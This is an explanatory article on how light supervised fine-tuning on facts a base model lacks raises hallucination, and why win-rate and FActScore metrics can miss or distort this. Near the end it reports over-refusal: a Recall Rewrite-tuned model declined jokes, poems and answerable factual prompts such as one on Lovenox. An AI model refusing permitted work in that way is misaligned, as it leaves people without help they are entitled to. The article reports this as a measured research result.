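# How light fine-tuning can make language models less factual, and why preference scores miss it

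## Light fine-tuning, hallucination and preference scores

Light fine-tuning turns a language model that only continues text into one that answers questions and follows instructions. A developer trains an existing model a little further on a small set of example answers, roughly a thousand to a few tens of thousands. The resulting model usually reads like a competent assistant, but it may state more falsehoods than it did before, particularly when the example answers contain facts the model had not learned. Most of the controlled evidence for this comes from open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The largest current assistants get much more training, so the findings may not apply to them unchanged.

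### From base model to assistant

Fine-tuning starts from a base model, which is a language model that has been pretrained but not yet trained to act as an assistant. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it, over an enormous body of text. Storing the fact that Paris is in France helps it predict sentences about Paris, so base models end up with a good deal of factual knowledge. That knowledge is awkward to extract because a base model may well follow a bare question with a second question, since lists of questions are common on the web. Researchers who want an answer usually put a few solved examples before the question and let the model continue the pattern.

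Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) removes the need for this. Each training example pairs a prompt *x* with a target answer made of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, and the model goes on doing next-token prediction, now on the answer. The loss for one example is

loss = −[log p(*y*₁ | *x*) + log p(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + log p(*y*₃ | *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂) + …]

where each p is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually stands in the example. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that the sum goes down.

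The loss formula has no separate terms for phrasing and facts. Suppose the example answer is "Benedict is in Hubbard County", and the model gives the word "is" a probability of 0.9 but "Hubbard" only 0.01. With natural logarithms, "is" adds about 0.1 to the loss and "Hubbard" about 4.6. The missing fact therefore adds far more to the loss than the phrasing does, so training adjusts the model most strongly to predict it. These probabilities are invented, but the pattern will be roughly the same for any fact the model lacks. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) describes factual examples as carrying two intertwined signals, one about how to answer and the other about which claims to produce.

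Two models from 2023 made light fine-tuning popular. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's base model, on 52,000 demonstrations for under $600. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generated the demonstrations, according to the announcement by Stanford CRFM (2023), the university centre behind the project. Alpaca is therefore an imitation model, which is a model fine-tuned on the outputs of a stronger one.

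In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on a much smaller set of 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning or preference data. Of the examples, 750 came from community sources such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. They trained the model for up to 15 passes through the examples. Its predictive loss on held-out text did not track the quality of its answers, so they chose which version to keep by hand, using 50 held-out prompts.

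LIMA did surprisingly well, and Zhou and colleagues took this as support for their superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, while later tuning teaches it which format to use with users. If that is right, a fairly small set of examples should be enough for tuning.

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) challenges the hypothesis by comparing 1,000 LIMA-style examples with 1,000 task-specific ones. The task-specific examples produced much better results on grade-school mathematics and multi-step question answering, so tuning can teach more than chat format, at least for reasoning. Even if the hypothesis is broadly true, an example teaches more than format when it requires a fact the base model lacks. This can happen because example answers come from people or stronger models, whose knowledge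 may not match the base model's.

### Guesses and forgotten facts

A hallucination is a fluent statement that contradicts the facts (some writers prefer "confabulation"). A fine-tuned model can produce one in two different ways, and experiments that find "more hallucination" do not always measure the same kind.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked one of Google's base models "Where is Benedict located?" The expected answer is Hubbard County, in Minnesota. The model's answers included Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never the right county. If a fine-tuned version of that model confidently replies "Texas", it has made an *unsupported guess*. Fine-tuning didn't make it forget the answer, because the base model didn't know it, and "I don't know" would have been a better reply.

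Fine-tuning can also produce *forgotten facts*, which a model gave correctly before the training but gets wrong afterwards. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on invented facts, for instance that a city called Bergadena is in Greece. The models then gave wrong answers about real cities such as Milan. Refusing to answer would be a poor remedy here, because the base model could answer these questions correctly.

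A user who reads a wrong answer can't tell which of the two it is, and a researcher can tell only by testing the base model first. Definitions of "hallucination" also vary with what the researcher wants to study. Kaplan and colleagues use the word only for wrong answers to questions that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning, so they would not count "Texas".

### Win rates

Developers who want to know whether fine-tuning has improved a model often ask a judge, either a person or another language model, to compare answers in pairs. To evaluate LIMA, Zhou and colleagues had it and five rival models each answer 300 prompts once. Crowd workers then saw a prompt with two answers and marked the better one, or neither. They rated LIMA's answer as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. The researchers then repeated the comparisons with GPT-4 as the judge. On a shared set of 50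 comparisons, GPT-4 agreed with the crowd workers 78% of the time, while the crowd workers agreed with one another 82% of the time. This made model judges look like a reasonable and much cheaper substitute.

AlpacaEval turns this procedure into a standard test. The model under test answers 805 prompts. For each prompt, a judge model picks the better of two answers, one from the tested model and one from a baseline model. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the tested model wins. In the default set-up described by EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, GPT-4 Turbo is both the baseline and the judge.

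Researchers freely change both the baseline and the judge. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, used their own fine-tuned models as the baseline, and Kaplan and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B as the judge. The "AlpacaEval" figures in two papers may therefore measure quite different things. A 50% win rate means that the judge preferred the model's answers as often as the baseline's, so if the baseline makes many errors, the model may too.

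Preference scores may also miss factual errors because many of the prompts don't call for a factual answer. Lin and colleagues used one of their models to pick out the AlpacaEval prompts that do, and it found 241, or about three in ten. The others ask for things like stories, advice or rewriting, where there may be little to get factually wrong. According to AlpacaEval's own documentation, automatic judges may also favour style over factuality.

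### Factuality scores

The simplest factuality score is closed-book accuracy, the share of factual questions that a model answers correctly without documents or search. Gekhman and colleagues compute it by exact match, so a model's answer to "Where is Paris located?" counts as correct only if it matches the reference answer, "France".

Closed-book accuracy is easy to check and hard to dispute, but it detects forgotten facts much better than unsupported guesses. If fine-tuning makes the model forget the answer about Milan, accuracy drops. On the Benedict question, the model scored zero before fine-tuning and still scores zero afterwards, whether it answers "Texas" or "I don't know", because exact match gives falsehoods and refusals the same score. A model could start guessing on every question it used to decline, and its closed-book accuracy would hardly change, or might even rise slightly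 by luck.

Longer answers need another method, since most of them mix true and false statements. The usual one is *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023). First, a person or a language model breaks the answer into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information. Then a person or a model checks each statement against a chosen source, normally Wikipedia. An answer's score is the fraction of its statements that the source supports, and a model's score is the average over its answers. The later open-source version, *OpenFActScore* (2025), keeps the same two steps.

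Min and colleagues give a labelled example from a biography of the entertainer Ylona Garcia. One sentence lists television shows in which she has appeared, and it breaks into eight claims, paraphrased here:

| Claim | Label |
|---|---|
| Garcia has been on several television programmes | Supported |
| Garcia took part in *ASAP* | Supported |
| The full name of *ASAP* is All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party | Supported |
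| *ASAP* is a television programme | Supported |
| Garcia took part in *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera* | Not supported |
| *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera* is a television programme | Irrelevant |
| Garcia took part in *Maalaala Mo Kaya* | Not supported |
| *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a television programme | Irrelevant |

If this sentence were the whole biography, its score would be 4/8, or 50%. The two "irrelevant" claims, which only expand on claims that had already failed, still count in the denominator, since the published averages can be reproduced only if they do. Leaving them out would give 4/6. For ChatGPT, 50.0% of the total was supported and 14.2% were refusals, and 50.0 divided by the remaining 85.8 gives the reported score of 58.3%.

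The example also shows how rough the measure is. Every claim has the same weight, so the remark that *ASAP* is a television programme counts as much as a statement about what Garcia did with her career, and a writer could raise the score by adding more easy claims like that. The label "not supported" covers both claims that Wikipedia contradicts and claims that it does not mention, so an unsupported claim is not necessarily false. Min and colleagues searched the whole web for 30 unsupported claims by ChatGPT about little-known people and found support for three. The sample is small, but it suggests that most of the unsupported claims are real errors, or at least claims that nobody can confirm.

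Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so nearly everyone now uses a model for both steps. The best automatic versions came within two percentage points of the human score for a whole system. They were much less reliable on single claims, but errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the average.

### What happens to refusals

A model that declines to write a biography makes no claims, so the share of its claims that are supported is undefined. Min and colleagues average only over the prompts that the model answers. Becker and colleagues average over all prompts and count each refusal as fully supported, presumably because a refusal contains no falsehood.

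The choice matters a lot. In Min and colleagues' data, ChatGPT's score fell from 80% on the most famous people to 16% on the most obscure. Imagine a test with just two prompts, one of each kind:

| What the model does | Average without refusals | Average with refusals as fully supported |
|---|---|---|
| Answers both | 48% | 48% |
| Declines the obscure person | 80% | 90% |
| Declines the famous person | 16% | 58% |

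Declining the obscure person raises both averages, which is reasonable because the model avoids a biography it would mostly have made up. In the last row, the model refuses where it was reliable and keeps inventing things about the person it knows least, yet the second average still rises by ten points.

If a model refuses a share *r* of the prompts and averages *s* on the rest, the second method, which scores each refusal as 1, gives *r* + (1 − *r*)*s*. Replacing any imperfect answer with a refusal always raises this score, whatever the model knew.

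One of the models that Becker and colleagues trained declined 252 of 500 biographies. In the biographies it did write, 56.2% of all claims had support, yet its FActScore on their method was 76.4%. The formula implies that the average over the written biographies alone was about 52%. The 76.4% is a fair figure for someone who mainly wants to avoid reading falsehoods, but 52% is closer to what a reader can expect from a biography the model writes. A reader who sees only the 76.4% could easily mistake it for the average over the written biographies.

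Even when refusals are left out of the average, a model can still raise its score by declining the hard cases, as the table shows. Writing less has a similar effect if the model keeps to well-known facts, because FActScore measures precision (the share of a model's claims that have support) and not how much the model says. The original version therefore lowers the score of answers with fewer than ten claims. Lin and colleagues switched this penalty off because they expected thin answers to score poorly on AlpacaEval anyway. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate and the average number of claims next to the score. Without those two numbers, a rise in FActScore is hard to interpret.

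### The two scores side by side

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model on a few thousand excellent answers, written by people who know a good deal that the model does not. The new model writes in full, well-ordered paragraphs, and the judge prefers it to the previous version on most of the 805 prompts. Calculating this win rate doesn't involve comparing claims with a source, so any fact-checking depends on what the judge happens to know and apply. A closed-book test or FActScore would need a separate set of questions and a separate run, and a developer who sees the win rate rising has no obvious reason to run either. The win rate could therefore rise while factual accuracy falls, without the developer noticing.

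## Training on unknown facts in controlled question-answering experiments

To test whether new facts in the example answers lower factual accuracy, an experimenter must know which facts are new to the model. Gekhman and colleagues developed a way to sort training examples by what the base model already knows, then varied the share of unfamiliar ones. They used short factual questions, which are less realistic than chat but have answers that are much easier to check.

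### Deciding what a model knows

Asking a base model a question once doesn't reveal much about what it knows, because the answer can change with the solved examples in the prompt and the way the answer is generated. *Greedy decoding* takes the most probable token at every step, so the same prompt always gives the same answer. *Sampling* draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. The temperature, *T*, controls how varied the results are, and *T* = 0 corresponds to greedy decoding.

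Gekhman and colleagues asked the model each question with 10 different prompts, each containing four randomly chosen solved examples of the same kind of question. For each prompt, they collected one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers at *T* = 0.5. They define P_Correct(*q*, *a*; *M*, *T*) as the probability that model *M* gives the correct answer *a* to question *q* at temperature *T* when the examples in the prompt are random. They estimate this probability as the share of correct answers, out of 10 for greedy decoding and 160 for sampling.

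The two estimates place each question in one of four categories. The scheme is called SliCK, for "Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge":

| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Example question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All correct | Any result | Who founded Science of Mind? | Ernest Holmes |
| MaybeKnown | Some correct | Any result | What is the capital of Toledo District? | Punta Gorda |
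| WeaklyKnown | None correct | At least one correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | Journalist |
| Unknown | None correct | None correct | Where is Benedict located? | Hubbard County |

For Toledo District, the greedy answer was Punta Gorda with some prompts and Belmopan with others. For Scott McGrew, greedy decoding gave answers such as "film director" and "actor", and "journalist" appeared only among the sampled answers. The researchers count all three upper categories as Known, since a model that sometimes gives the right answer presumably has some association with the fact. This rule is generous for questions like the one about McGrew, because 160 attempts might well produce a common occupation by luck.

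The categories are estimates, and a question near a boundary can change category on a retest. If a model answers a question correctly with 95% of possible prompts, the chance of ten correct greedy answers in a row is only about 60%, so the question will often be classed as MaybeKnown. Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), who applied SliCK to two open models in *Gradual Learning*, point out that individual facts can change category between tests even without training.

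Exact matching adds some error too. "Minnesota" would count as a wrong answer about Benedict, although Hubbard County is in Minnesota. Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 answers that had failed to match and found that 90 were wrong, while the other 10 were paraphrases or were more or less specific than the reference. The Unknown label still seems fairly reliable, since none of the models they fine-tuned on a single category or on the natural mixture got more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right.

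### Early and late in training

The base model was PaLM 2-S, the middle of five sizes in Google's PaLM 2 family. The questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset that turns Wikidata entries into questions with fixed wording. Each entry links a subject to an object through a relation, such as the country a place is in. Gekhman and colleagues picked 12 relations at random and built training sets of 6,142 examples each, with the same mix of relations, varying only the share of Unknown examples.

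They also made sure that no subject or answer in the test questions appeared in the training examples. A model therefore can't learn the test answers during fine-tuning and has to rely on what it learned before. If one fine-tuned model scores lower than another on the test, it is making less use of that earlier knowledge.

The researchers trained each model for 50 *epochs*, or passes through the training set. After each epoch, they measured its accuracy on a separate set of development questions. Accuracy on these questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, and keeping the version from that point is called *early stopping*. By epoch 50, every model could reproduce all its training answers.

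The models learned Unknown examples much more slowly than Known ones. At the early-stopping point, a model had typically learned most of the Known examples but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. A training set with more Unknown examples also has fewer Known ones, which might lower accuracy by itself. To separate the two effects, the researchers trained a second series of models on the same sets with the Unknown examples deleted. With early stopping, the two series had nearly the same test accuracy, so the Unknown examples had done almost no harm by then. After 50 epochs, the models trained on Unknown examples did worse than their counterparts, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown examples.

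The researchers then trained models on one category at a time, and one more on the natural mixture in the dataset, in which somewhat over a third of the examples are Unknown:

| Training examples | All test questions, early stopping | All test questions, 50 epochs | HighlyKnown questions, early stopping | HighlyKnown questions, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
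| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 98.0% | 95.5% |

Even the best overall accuracy is below 44%, mostly because a third of the test questions are Unknown and nearly every model fails on those.

Training on Unknown examples alone did by far the most damage, lowering overall accuracy from 37.5% to 25.8%. Accuracy on the test's 2,464 HighlyKnown questions fell from 95.6% to 55.8%, a net loss of about 980 answers that the model used to give with every prompt. This loss accounts for more than nine points of the overall fall. MaybeKnown questions account for about four more, and small gains on the two lowest categories offset nearly two. The added errors are therefore mainly forgotten facts, not unsupported guesses.

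The model trained on the natural mixture lost only 1.7 points between early stopping and epoch 50, even though a large share of its training examples were Unknown. A developer whose training set resembles this mixture should therefore expect a much smaller drop than in the extreme case.

Training on MaybeKnown examples gave better overall results than training on HighlyKnown examples, although the HighlyKnown set caused almost no forgetting. At early stopping, the MaybeKnown set raised accuracy on MaybeKnown test questions to 69.9%, compared with 60.1% for the HighlyKnown set, and barely changed accuracy on HighlyKnown questions. A model seems to get better at recalling facts it half knows by practising on similar ones, and a developer who keeps only the most familiar examples would lose this benefit.

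### The cost of each learned example

Gekhman and colleagues also fitted a linear formula to the results, with one data point for every epoch of every model in the series that varied the Unknown share:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (Known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (Unknown examples learned ÷ all examples)

Accuracy is in percentage points, and an example counts as learned once the model answers it correctly. The formula explains 86% of the variation in test accuracy (*R*² = 0.86). This probably overstates the fit somewhat, because successive epochs of the same run are not independent observations.

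For the training set with equal numbers of Known and Unknown examples, the formula gives 36.9 + 7.3 × 0.5, or about 40.6%, if the model has learned all the Known examples and none of the Unknown ones. Learning the Unknown half as well subtracts 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points, which leaves 36.4%. The real model also fell by 4.2 points, from 43.0% at early stopping to 38.8% after 50 epochs, although both calculated levels are about 2.4 points too low. The close match in the size of the fall is partly luck, because at early stopping the real model had not learned quite all of the Known half and had already learned a little of the Unknown half.

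The formula is less accurate when all the training examples are Unknown. It predicts a fall of 8.3 points, from 36.9% to 28.6%, but the observed fall was 11.7 points. It is best read as a rough summary of results for mixed training sets.

Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that the models had not been trained on. The researchers tested the models on seven other relations, including "Who founded [E]?" and "Who is the author of [E]?". They had already removed five that were too close to the training questions, such as "Where did [E] die?", which may draw on the same knowledge as "Where was [E] born?". Refitting the formula gave coefficients of 36.2, +3.2 and −3.0, with an *R*² of 0.95. Learning the Unknown half of a 50/50 set would therefore lower accuracy by about 1.5 points on unfamiliar kinds of question, roughly a third of the drop on familiar ones. The largest drops were about 6 points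 on the new relations and about 14 on the original ones.

### Replacing unknown answers with "I don't know"

Developers can avoid this damage by stopping training early or by filtering out the Unknown examples. But when they fine-tune on many tasks at once, each task may have a different best stopping point, and a model that never sees an Unknown example gets no training in declining to answer. Gekhman and colleagues therefore tried keeping the Unknown questions in the 50/50 set and changing their target answer to "I don't know".

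The resulting model answered 58.7% of the test questions at early stopping, and 61.8% of those answers were right. After 50 epochs it answered 55.6%, and accuracy on the answered questions was still 61.8%. The ordinary 50/50 model answered every question, so the comparison is easier to follow with all test questions in the denominator:

| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
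| Ordinary answers, early stopping | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" answers, early stopping | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| Ordinary answers, 50 epochs | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" answers, 50 epochs | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

At early stopping, the change removes about 35 points of wrong answers and about 7 points of right ones. Removing about five wrong answers for every right answer lost seems worthwhile for most uses. The model with refusals would still rank lower on closed-book accuracy (36.3% against 43.0%), which gives no credit for a refusal. Although the 61.8% figure stays steady, the share of all questions the model answers correctly falls by about two points as it refuses more. The ordinary model loses 4.2 points over the same period.

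### Reproduction on open models

Gekhman and colleagues tested only one base model, because sorting the whole dataset required generating more than 15 million answers. Kaplan and colleagues have since repeated the basic experiment on three open models. They used SliCK to select 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown examples from EntityQuestions, and measured forgetting on other HighlyKnown questions kept out of the training set.

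The smallest model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 93% on these held-out questions within the first one or two epochs. As it then began to learn the Unknown facts, its accuracy dropped by about 15 points to 78%, levelling off once it had learned nearly all of them. In a control run with only the Known examples, accuracy stayed stable and ended at 95.8%. This is good evidence that the new facts caused the drop, since many further passes over familiar facts didn't.

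The larger models lost somewhat less. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion both ended at around 85% to 86%, 11 to 12 points below their control runs. Losses were larger on less firmly known facts. All three models lost 18 to 21 points on MaybeKnown questions, so a test with only HighlyKnown questions understates the total loss.

However, leaving out the Unknown examples had a side effect in the smallest model. In its control run, accuracy on WeaklyKnown questions fell from about 15–17% before training to about 5%, while the model that also learned Unknown facts stayed near 14%. Training only on very familiar facts may make less familiar ones harder to recall. The results of Gekhman and colleagues show a similar pattern. At early stopping, the model trained on their HighlyKnown set scored 9.0% on WeaklyKnown questions, compared with 14.1% for the model trained on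 the natural mixture.

### Which questions suffer

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines where the errors turn up. The researchers invented 3,000 people and gave each a birth year, a death year, a university and a major subject. They continued the pretraining of a base model (mainly Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters) on the biographies of 2,000 of these people. They then drew familiar facts for fine-tuning from half of these biographies and test questions from the other half. They left the remaining 1,000 people out of the pretraining, so facts about them stayed unknown to the model.

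For comparison, the researchers first fine-tuned a model on familiar facts of all four kinds. They then replaced all the examples of one kind, such as birth years, with facts about unknown people. Accuracy on birth-year questions about familiar people fell from 54.9% to 25.2%. The results for the other three kinds were similar, with an average loss of about 54% of the original accuracy. Accuracy on the kinds of fact that had stayed familiar fell by less than 3% on average.

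On real questions from EntityQuestions, the models' accuracy fell from 19.9% to an average of about 16.4%, a drop of only about 3.5 percentage points but around 18% of their original accuracy. When the researchers repeated the whole experiment with real facts instead of invented people, the loss on the affected kind of question was smaller but still large, at 37%.

Next, Dang and colleagues varied the share of unfamiliar facts within one kind of fact, in steps from 5% to 100%. When they kept the remaining familiar examples of that kind in the training set, accuracy declined slowly until the unknown facts dominated. When they removed those familiar examples, accuracy fell sharply even with only a few unknown ones left. The overall share of unknown facts is therefore a poor guide to the risk. However, they didn't train a model without any questions of that kind, so it is hard to say how much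 of the loss comes from the unknown facts and how much from the lack of familiar ones.

The same researchers also built 12 reasoning tasks from the four kinds of fact and made the facts in one task at a time unfamiliar. Accuracy usually fell most on the task with the unfamiliar facts. It fell from 70.7% to 14.1% on the task of giving every other letter in the first word of a person's major, and from 77.7% to 56.2% on judging whether two people had gone to the same university, where guessing would achieve about 50%. Accuracy on the other reasoning tasks hardly changed. Plain factual questions showed a larger average drop, but the effect was very uneven. Accuracy on questions about majors fell from 29.7% to 15.7% when the facts in one task about majors were unfamiliar, but rose slightly after the same change in another.

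The damage seems to spread more through similar wording than through similar meaning. Dang and colleagues trained models on unfamiliar facts in each task, then tested them on new versions of it. If the original asks whether someone's birth year is odd, one version asks in almost the same words whether it is even, and another asks the original question in very different words. Performance fell by an average of 16.6% on versions with similar wording but a different meaning, and by 6.7% on versions with the same meaning but different wording.

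The order of the examples also affects accuracy. In one test, 80% of the training examples contained unknown facts and 20% contained familiar ones. When the familiar examples all came at the end, accuracy on the four kinds of fact came close to that of a model trained only on familiar facts. Mixing the same examples gave lower accuracy. Familiar examples at the end still helped when they did not cover every kind of fact, so the benefit does not come only from rehearsing the affected questions.

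### Number of passes

An epoch is a poor unit for comparing experiments because the amount of training in it depends on the size of the dataset and the number of examples used for each update of the model's parameters. Stopping after a few epochs therefore does not necessarily make light fine-tuning safe. Gekhman and colleagues used 128 examples per update, so one epoch was 48 updates and early stopping came after roughly 240 to 480. Kaplan and colleagues used 16 examples per update on a larger dataset, which made about 1,000 updates per epoch, and each update was also bigger because their learning rate was five times as high, so it is not surprising that their models began to forget after only one or two epochs.

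Dang and colleagues directly tested the effect of more updates, though in continued pretraining rather than fine-tuning. With 16 examples per update, unfamiliar birth years lowered accuracy on birth-year questions from 65.5% to 56.0%. With one example per update, which meant 16 times as many updates, they lowered it from 41.9% to 1.9%.

Their fine-tuning results are another reason for caution about short runs. When every fact of one kind was unfamiliar, the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 52% of its accuracy on that kind after one epoch and about as much after 20. A Qwen 2.5 model with 32 billion parameters lost 74% after one epoch. So a few epochs aren't harmless in general, though they may be harmless when the training set also has plenty of familiar examples of the same kind, as in the mixed sets of Gekhman and colleagues.

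None of these experiments trained a model with a recipe like LIMA's, so any conclusion about such a recipe is an inference. Dang and colleagues regard one to five epochs as typical, whereas LIMA used up to 15, more than early stopping allowed in the PaLM experiments. Choosing the final version by answer quality also may not favour the one that retains the most facts. A set of 1,000 varied examples may touch many subjects only once or twice, so some kinds of fact could easily appear only in unfamiliar examples.

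On the other hand, 1,000 examples contain fewer new facts in total, and 15 passes over them show the model only 15,000 examples, compared with at least 30,000 before early stopping in the PaLM experiments. Many passes over a small set look like the riskier form of light fine-tuning, but how much LIMA forgot, if anything, is unknown. A developer could measure forgetting with fairly little work by testing the model after each epoch on a few hundred questions that the base model answers reliably.

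## Unknown claims inside ordinary instruction data

In the question-answering experiments, each training example contains a single fact. Answers in ordinary instruction data are much longer and may make 15 or 20 claims, most of which the base model can already reproduce. A few unknown claims among many known ones might do less harm than a training set full of unknown answers. To test this, researchers have to sort the claims in each answer into known and unknown, edit the answer accordingly and compare the resulting models.

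### Known claims in a long answer

Becker and colleagues break each training answer into atomic claims and leave out any the prompt supplies. A claim is known if it belongs to the base model's *parametric knowledge*, what the model can produce from its parameters without looking anything up. The definition also covers knowledge an answer uses without stating. Writing a haiku, for example, requires knowing that the form has three lines.

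Checking a training answer against Wikipedia doesn't show whether the model knows the claims in it, because a model can have learned false claims and many true claims are unknown to it. Researchers can't observe a model's knowledge directly, so they estimate it from the model's behaviour.

Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, use *claim-conditioned probability* (CCP). For each token in a claim, they take the tokens that the base model considers most likely in that position. Another model judges whether putting each of these in its place would keep the meaning, contradict it or do neither. The score of a token *x* is

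CCP(*x*) = probability of tokens that keep the meaning ÷ probability of tokens that keep or contradict it

and the uncertainty of the whole claim is 1 minus the product of its tokens' scores.

In an invented example, an answer says that a city has 2 million inhabitants, and the base model gives "2" a probability of 0.2, "3" 0.3 and "roughly" 0.4. The score excludes "roughly" because it neither keeps nor contradicts the meaning, which gives 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.4. The ordinary token probability of 0.2 mixes uncertainty about phrasing with uncertainty about the fact.

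Wu and colleagues' method, UNITcut, labels the most uncertain quarter of the claims in a dataset as unfamiliar, and a language model rewrites the answers without them. The threshold is relative, so UNITcut removes a quarter of the claims even if the model being fine-tuned knows nearly all of them. The uncertainty measure, CCP, also works poorly for reasoning. If a model wrongly writes *a* = 3 and then correctly computes *b* = *a* + 1 = 4, the second step can look certain although it is wrong. The researchers therefore apply the method only to prompts that ask for information.

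For prompts that call for facts, Lin and colleagues' method, FLAME, replaces the human answers with the base model's own. The model writes 10 answers to each of these prompts after seeing five similar examples. FLAME assumes these answers will stay within the model's knowledge, so it doesn't estimate that knowledge claim by claim. It keeps the human answers to all other prompts.

This approach grew out of a pilot study with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The base model's biographies had a FActScore of 39.1% when it wrote them unaided and 55.4% when it had access to retrieved documents. Yet the model fine-tuned on the biographies written with documents scored 35.7%, while the one fine-tuned on the unaided biographies scored 37.9%. The difference is small and the test covered only 183 people, but the more accurate training data did not bring the improvement one would expect.

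A weakness in FLAME's assumption is that base models hallucinate too. In the same pilot study, the unaided base model made about 22 errors and only 14 correct claims per biography. Becker and colleagues therefore developed *Evidence Rewrite*, which checks the model's own answers against Wikipedia and keeps only the supported claims. Because this filtering removes many claims, the base model first expands its answer in a "brainstorming" step.

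### One answer through Recall Rewrite

Becker and colleagues' main method, *Recall Rewrite*, starts from the human answer and questions the base model about each claim in it, much as SliCK does with whole questions. Their training data come from OpenAssistant (OASST1), a collection of conversations written by volunteers. One prompt asks what dark matter is. The human answer says that dark matter is hypothetical, does not interact with the electromagnetic field, and makes up about 85% of the matter in the known universe.

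OpenAI's GPT-5 mini splits this answer into claims, eight of which require factual knowledge. For the 85% claim, it writes five differently worded questions, and the base model, Qwen 3 with 4 billion parameters, answers each twice. GPT-5 mini then judges whether each of the ten answers supports the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated. A claim counts as known if at least two questions produce a supporting answer and no more than two produce a contradicting one.

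All ten answers give 27%, so the claim fails on both counts. The other seven claims pass easily, with at least eight supporting answers each. GPT-5 mini then rewrites the original answer without the 85% figure and leaves the rest unchanged. If too little remained to answer the prompt, it would write a refusal instead.

The deleted figure is correct. The base model seems to confuse it with a related fact, dark matter's share of all mass and energy in the universe, which is about 27%. Recall Rewrite isn't meant to correct this error. It only keeps fine-tuning from training the model to state a number it doesn't recall.

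Of the claims that require knowledge in the 3,468 training examples, the method classed 21% as unknown, or between two and three per answer. It turned 302 answers into refusals, and more than a third of the remaining answers lost no claims.

Some of these decisions are clearly wrong. The method removed the claim that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596 because answers to three questions also named a wrong city, even though nine of the ten answers gave the right year. It also replaced the answer to a simple logic puzzle about pizza with a refusal, even though it had found no unknown claims in that answer. About 19% of the removed claims had no contradicting answers and failed only because too few answers supported them. "Unknown" here means a claim failed a fairly strict test, so the model may still know some of these facts.

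### Effects on biographies

Becker and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen base model for five epochs on each version of the data and asked for biographies of 500 people. The unsupported counts below follow from the other figures:

| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original human answers | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0% | 34.1% |
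| UNITcut | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 45.1% | 43.1% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | about 5,000 | 42.3% | 39.9% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2% | 76.4% |

The UNITcut result is perhaps the most convincing evidence that the effect occurs in ordinary instruction data. The model trained on UNITcut data refuses no more often than the one trained on the original answers and makes almost as many supported claims, but about a third fewer unsupported ones. Evidence Rewrite also helps, though it reduces the number of supported claims more. Training on the model's own unchecked answers, as in FLAME, brought no improvement.

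Recall Rewrite has by far the highest scores, but the model declines to write half of the biographies and makes about half as many supported claims. Excluding refusals from the average reduces the gain in FActScore over standard SFT from 42 points to about 19.

Even these averages cover different people. The Recall Rewrite model declined to write 252 of the biographies. The model trained on the original answers attempted 248 of those, and in 224 of its attempts, fewer than 40% of the claims were true. Both models wrote about another 248 people. For this group, the original-answers model averaged 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims per biography, and the Recall Rewrite model averaged 10.3 true and 8.0 false. The share of true claims therefore rose from about 49% to 56%, a gain of about eight points before rounding, compared with 20 in the full table.

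Recall Rewrite thus mainly teaches the model when to decline. It does this well on biographies, because among the people the tuned model refused to write about, the original model was mostly right about only one, the Brazilian president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. The tuned model was less selective on WildHalu, a test with 500 subjects from areas such as finance, geography and computing. It refused 55 prompts, including eight on which at least 70% of the original model's claims were true. One of the eight was about Lovenox, an anti-clotting drug, and all 21 of the original model's claims about it were supported.

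The Recall Rewrite model also refused prompts that need no facts. On an instruction-following test, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for things like jokes and poems. Some of the 302 refusals in its training data had replaced answers to similar requests, so it probably learned to refuse from those examples.

### Varying only the share of known claims

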